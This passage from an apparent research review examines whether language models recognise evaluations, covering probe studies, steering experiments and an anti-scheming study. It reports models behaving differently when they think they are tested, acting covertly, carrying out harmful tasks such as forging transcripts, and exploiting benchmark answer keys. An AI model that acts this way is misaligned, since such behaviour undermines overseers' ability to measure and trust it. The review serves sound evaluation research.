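### Simpler explanations

Layout is the easiest to check. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a linear probe on a Llama model's activations in the usual way, using exam questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of real use. She then had another model rewrite real users' requests as exam questions, and the probe classified 94.5 percent of these as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic style, without the exam layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout and hardly at all to tone.

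Devbunova trained a linear probe on material in which layout and purpose varied separately, and the probe misclassified only 7.2 percent of the rewritten requests. So the activations contain information about more than layout. But all the real requests came from one collection of chats and the test prompts came from other collections, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collections. Neither version of the probe classified any prompts from two well-known sets of safety tests as tests, so neither could explain why a model behaves better on those sets.

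The layout of a test and awareness of being tested should affect a model's behavior differently. If lettered answer options make a model more careful, it should also be careful with a real user who writes that way, and less careful in a safety test that looks like casual chat. A model that works out that it is being tested should be careful in the chat-like test too.

Wording can also reveal that a prompt is a test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined 400 prompts that several studies use to score linear probes for evaluation awareness. A classifier that only counted words separated the tests from the real requests with an AUC of 0.993. Noël also rebuilt an earlier study's linear probes from shuffled labels, so that they carried no information about testing. The rebuilt probes still reached 70 to 116 percent of the study's published scores. Noël concludes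 that such scores are poor evidence that models represent being tested, but leaves open whether they do.

A model may also recognise a benchmark and retrieve its answer key, as in a case described in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). Its score then partly measures how well it exploits the benchmark. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to sort prompts into tests and real use and to explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90 percent of the stated reasons concerned layout or obviously invented details, such as mock websites. In the two largest models, about 60 percent did, and about 35 percent involved a remembered benchmark or an inference about the prompt's purpose. These stated reasons may differ from what determined the models' answers.

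A model can rely on surface cues and still be aware that it is being tested, just as a pilot in a simulator relies on cues to tell that the aircraft isn't real. The important question is whether a cue changes the model's behaviour directly or by leading it to something like the conclusion that this is a test. Uuk and colleagues give their top rating for construct validity only to studies that address the direct route, by testing or otherwise dealing with pattern matching, memorisation and mere compliance with instructions.

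### Changing the model and keeping the test the same

Human-factors researchers could never change only a pilot's beliefs to settle this kind of question. Jones could plant false information in a simulation, but that gave the controllers new information to deal with as well as a new belief. AI researchers can keep the prompt the same and change the network's internal state, or the reasoning it writes before it answers.

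*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) explains why this is a causal test. The model continues from the inserted reasoning as if it had written it. The prompt is the same with and without the insertion, so any change in the answer must come from the insertion and not from the prompt's layout, its wording or the model's memory of it. As the title indicates, the models tended not to mention the influence afterwards, which is a reason to prefer experiments to a model's own account of why it did something.

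Experiments that alter a model's recognition of a test can still mislead. The alteration may disrupt the network generally, so researchers compare its effects with those of random alterations. It may also change something besides test recognition, such as the model's caution, and this is harder to check.

#### Effects on what models say

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models from four families. They compared the models' internal signals, their remarks about testing, and the effect of altering the signals. For each model, they built linear probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation.

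In every model, a linear probe on at least one layer (a stage in the network's processing) distinguished honesty-test prompts from ordinary chat messages with an AUC above 0.7. The two sets also differ in topic, style and length, so Noël's objection applies to this score. However, the matched pairs make it less likely that the probes learned only those differences.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model scored their answers to 1,000 prompts from the honesty test on a scale from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for adapting strategically to the test. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers scored 0. The internal signal also poorly predicted which prompts would produce a remark, with a correlation below 0.19 in every layer of every model. The rarity of the remarks partly explains this, since even a perfect predictor of something that happens in 5 percent of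 cases would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.38. But in four of the six models, the linear probes did no better than random directions in the activations.

Heidari and colleagues then altered the activations of four models to make them more like the models' activations during an evaluation. At the most responsive layers, the average score for remarks rose by about 1.5 points in the smaller Qwen3 model, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger Olmo. The larger Qwen3 model gave irregular results and many empty answers.

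This result supports a modest causal claim about what models say, since strengthening a network's representation of Paris would presumably also make it mention Paris more often. The experiment didn't measure whether the models became more honest, more cautious or more willing to do harm.

Heidari and colleagues traced the signal's development using versions of Olmo that its developers publish from several stages of training. The signal was already present after pretraining, became stronger when the models were fine-tuned on example answers, and then changed little. Remarks became more common in the larger Olmo model, rising from 0.9 percent of answers after pretraining to 6.1 percent in the final reasoning version. Altering the signal had more effect at each successive stage in the smaller model, but the larger one responded most strongly before any fine-tuning, contrary to the study's summary,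 which describes an increase at every stage.

If a signal that distinguishes test questions from conversations appears in pretraining, the explanation for it does not have to be strategic. The two look different in books and on web pages, and telling them apart helps a network predict text. The signal's presence is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it to influence what assessors think.

#### Effects on what models do

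In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) measured what models did as well as what they said. They raised and lowered the tendency of three open-weight reasoning models to treat requests as tests, then gave the models harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. Each task had one version with a real university and another with an invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows the percentage of tasks each model carried out.

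| Model | University | Recognition weakened | Unmodified | Recognition strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 28.8 | 36.2 | 56.3 |
| QwQ | Invented | 53.0 | 69.7 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 | Real | 41.8 | 20.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 | Invented | 68.0 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 9.4 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| Distill-Qwen | Invented | 15.4 | 20.8 | 40.2 |

Strengthening test recognition made all three models carry out more harmful tasks, though the increase in Qwen3 was small. Assessors usually fear the opposite. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the altered models may have been trying to please an examiner or ignoring the consequences. Weakening recognition made two of the models somewhat safer but roughly doubled the number of harmful tasks that Qwen3 carried out. Abdelnabi and Salem take this as a sign that thoughts of being tested had been restraining Qwen3.

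The Qwen3 result has another possible explanation. Many of the remarks that Abdelnabi and Salem used to identify awareness mix suspicion of a test with concern about ethics, as when a model writes that the user may be checking whether it follows its guidelines. Altering a model based on such remarks could weaken its caution along with its suspicion. Abdelnabi and Salem acknowledge that the models' reasoning often mixes several concepts together, and say they use "aware" loosely.

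In the table, all three unmodified models did more harm when the university was invented than when it was real. If this was mainly because they recognised a pretence, weakening that recognition should narrow the difference. It narrowed from 33.5 points to 24.2 in QwQ and from 8.8 to 6.0 in Distill-Qwen, but widened from 17.4 to 26.2 in Qwen3. The altered models may still have recognised the pretence, especially Qwen3, which continued to identify many scenarios as hypothetical. Another, simpler reason for the difference is that a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist is less harmful.

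On two other sets of harmful requests, the alterations made no significant difference to whether the models complied. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that compliance may have been too hard to judge in long answers.

Nayan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a Llama model, using random alterations as a control. Moving the model's internal state towards "evaluation" made harmful requests succeed more often, and moving it towards "deployment" made them succeed less often, by up to 7.5 percentage points. The random alterations had no such effect, so the results are unlikely to come from disturbing the model in general. But when the team told models in words that a grader would assess their answers, compliance with harmful requests fell on average. The internal signal they altered may therefore have more to do with whether a request is hypothetical than with whether anyone is checking the answer.

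Assessors fear that models behave better when they think they are being tested, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found an effect in that direction. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, they changed what models wrote about their situation in their reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that covert behaviour became more common when they suppressed such reasoning and less common when they introduced thoughts about being evaluated, and calls this direct evidence that awareness affects measured safety.

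In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff also added and removed statements of awareness, this time in open-weight reasoning models. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, this had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) studied what models had learned in training about evaluations. Donnelly and colleagues report that such knowledge may make models score as safer even when the models never mention being evaluated. An experiment that only edits written reasoning could miss this effect. *Taken out of context* raises a similar worry.

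### Why the effects range from clear to small

Changing what a model writes may not change its internal state much. In Heidari's models, remarks about testing had little connection with the internal signal, so deleting a remark might not remove any recognition behind it. Knecht and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that statements of awareness had little influence on the answers they studied, but weaker evidence that recognition had no influence.

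The kind of behaviour matters too. Schoen's team measured covert actions, which a model has more reason to avoid if it thinks someone is watching, whereas it would have no such reason to change its answer to a sum. Their study was also about training models not to scheme, which might make a model respond more strongly when it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

A model that recognises a test may also conclude either that someone is checking, which is a reason to behave well, or that nothing is real, as Mythos 5 assumed. Suppose the first conclusion lowers the rate of harmful behaviour by 10 percentage points in half of a set of tasks, and the second raises it by 10 points in the other half. The average effect is zero, although recognition changed behaviour in every task. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for different kinds of task, because large opposite effects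 can average out to nearly zero.

Some of the experiments answer the circularity objection better than others. Schoen's results support the claim that reasoning about evaluation affected covert behaviour in the models studied. They don't show that the models would have reasoned this way unaided, and an inserted remark about evaluation might partly work by reminding a model of its rules. Abdelnabi and Salem's results, like Nayan's, show that an internal signal associated with tests can affect harmful conduct, but the signal may not be a belief about being tested.

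A clear causal effect does not show how much of the difference between tests and real use comes from recognition. In the phishing example, researchers could strengthen the model's recognition while it answers the real requests. If refusals rose from 90 to 93, recognition could account for 3 points of the 9-point difference, and researchers would have to look for the cause of the other 6 in the wording, the layout or the people making the requests.

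### Where the label directs attention

Dekker argued that the phrase "loss of situation awareness" directs attention to the pilot and away from the surrounding system. Saying "the model was aware" when a test stops being informative could similarly direct attention to the model and away from the test. If a model recognizes a scenario as a test because it mentions "Test University", the assessor has written an unconvincing scenario, but "the model was aware" describes only the model.

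Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to study how evaluation awareness grows with model size. They left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its smaller models showed "unusually strong awareness". They looked to the models for the cause, citing reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. For the reanalysis, Noël built linear probes for four Qwen models using 36 pairs of wordings for "this is an evaluation" and "this is real use". The smaller models scored higher than the larger ones with 18 of the pairs and lower with the other 18.

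Noël does not conclude that the wording caused the original result. But contaminated training data should affect the results under any wording, so trying several wordings could distinguish the two explanations, which leaving out the Qwen models could not do. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in scores across the experiment. Depending on the wording, a researcher could have found that awareness increased or decreased with model size. The experiment used only four models, but further experiments with two other model families also produced trends in both directions.

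People mostly used the phrase "situational awareness" to blame pilots, but with models they can also use it as an excuse to dismiss results. A critic can dismiss a good result by saying the model knew it was being tested, and a developer can dismiss a bad one by saying the model knew nothing was real. Neither claim explains the result without independent evidence of what the model recognised.

Defenders can answer that naming the capacity led researchers to improve the tests. Once assessors worry that a model may recognise a test, they have a reason to find out which features reveal it. Claims about evaluation awareness led Devbunova to separate layout from purpose, and the same concern led Souly and colleagues to make their simulated jobs more realistic. Nayan and colleagues now recommend giving models matched versions of a request, one resembling a test and the other real use. They also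 advise assessors to vary the templates and include harmless requests, which show how much the testing procedure alone changes the results.

In at least one case, an evaluator treated situational awareness as a reason not to draw a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside organisation declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the organisation's tests were unreliable. Dekker's investigators, by contrast, used their phrase to complete an explanation.

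This is a good defence of the concept as a tool for designing tests, and Endsley could make much the same case for its use in designing cockpit displays. Researchers might have made some of these improvements anyway, since layout affecting a model's answers is a problem for any benchmark. But the idea of awareness gave them a particular reason to ask whether a model that passes a test would behave the same way outside it.

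According to Donnelly and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2026) separate how recognisable a test is from how inclined a model is to act on recognising it. This makes it easier to tell whether a problem lies in the test or the model. Suppose one model recognises 80 percent of tests but behaves differently in only 5 percent of those, while another recognises 20 percent and behaves differently in 60 percent of those. Recognition then distorts 4 percent of the first model's results and 12 percent of the second's. If we measured only recognition, the first model would seem the bigger problem. More convincing tests would reduce the distortion in both, but the second model's developer would also have to find out why it so often behaves differently when it recognises a test.
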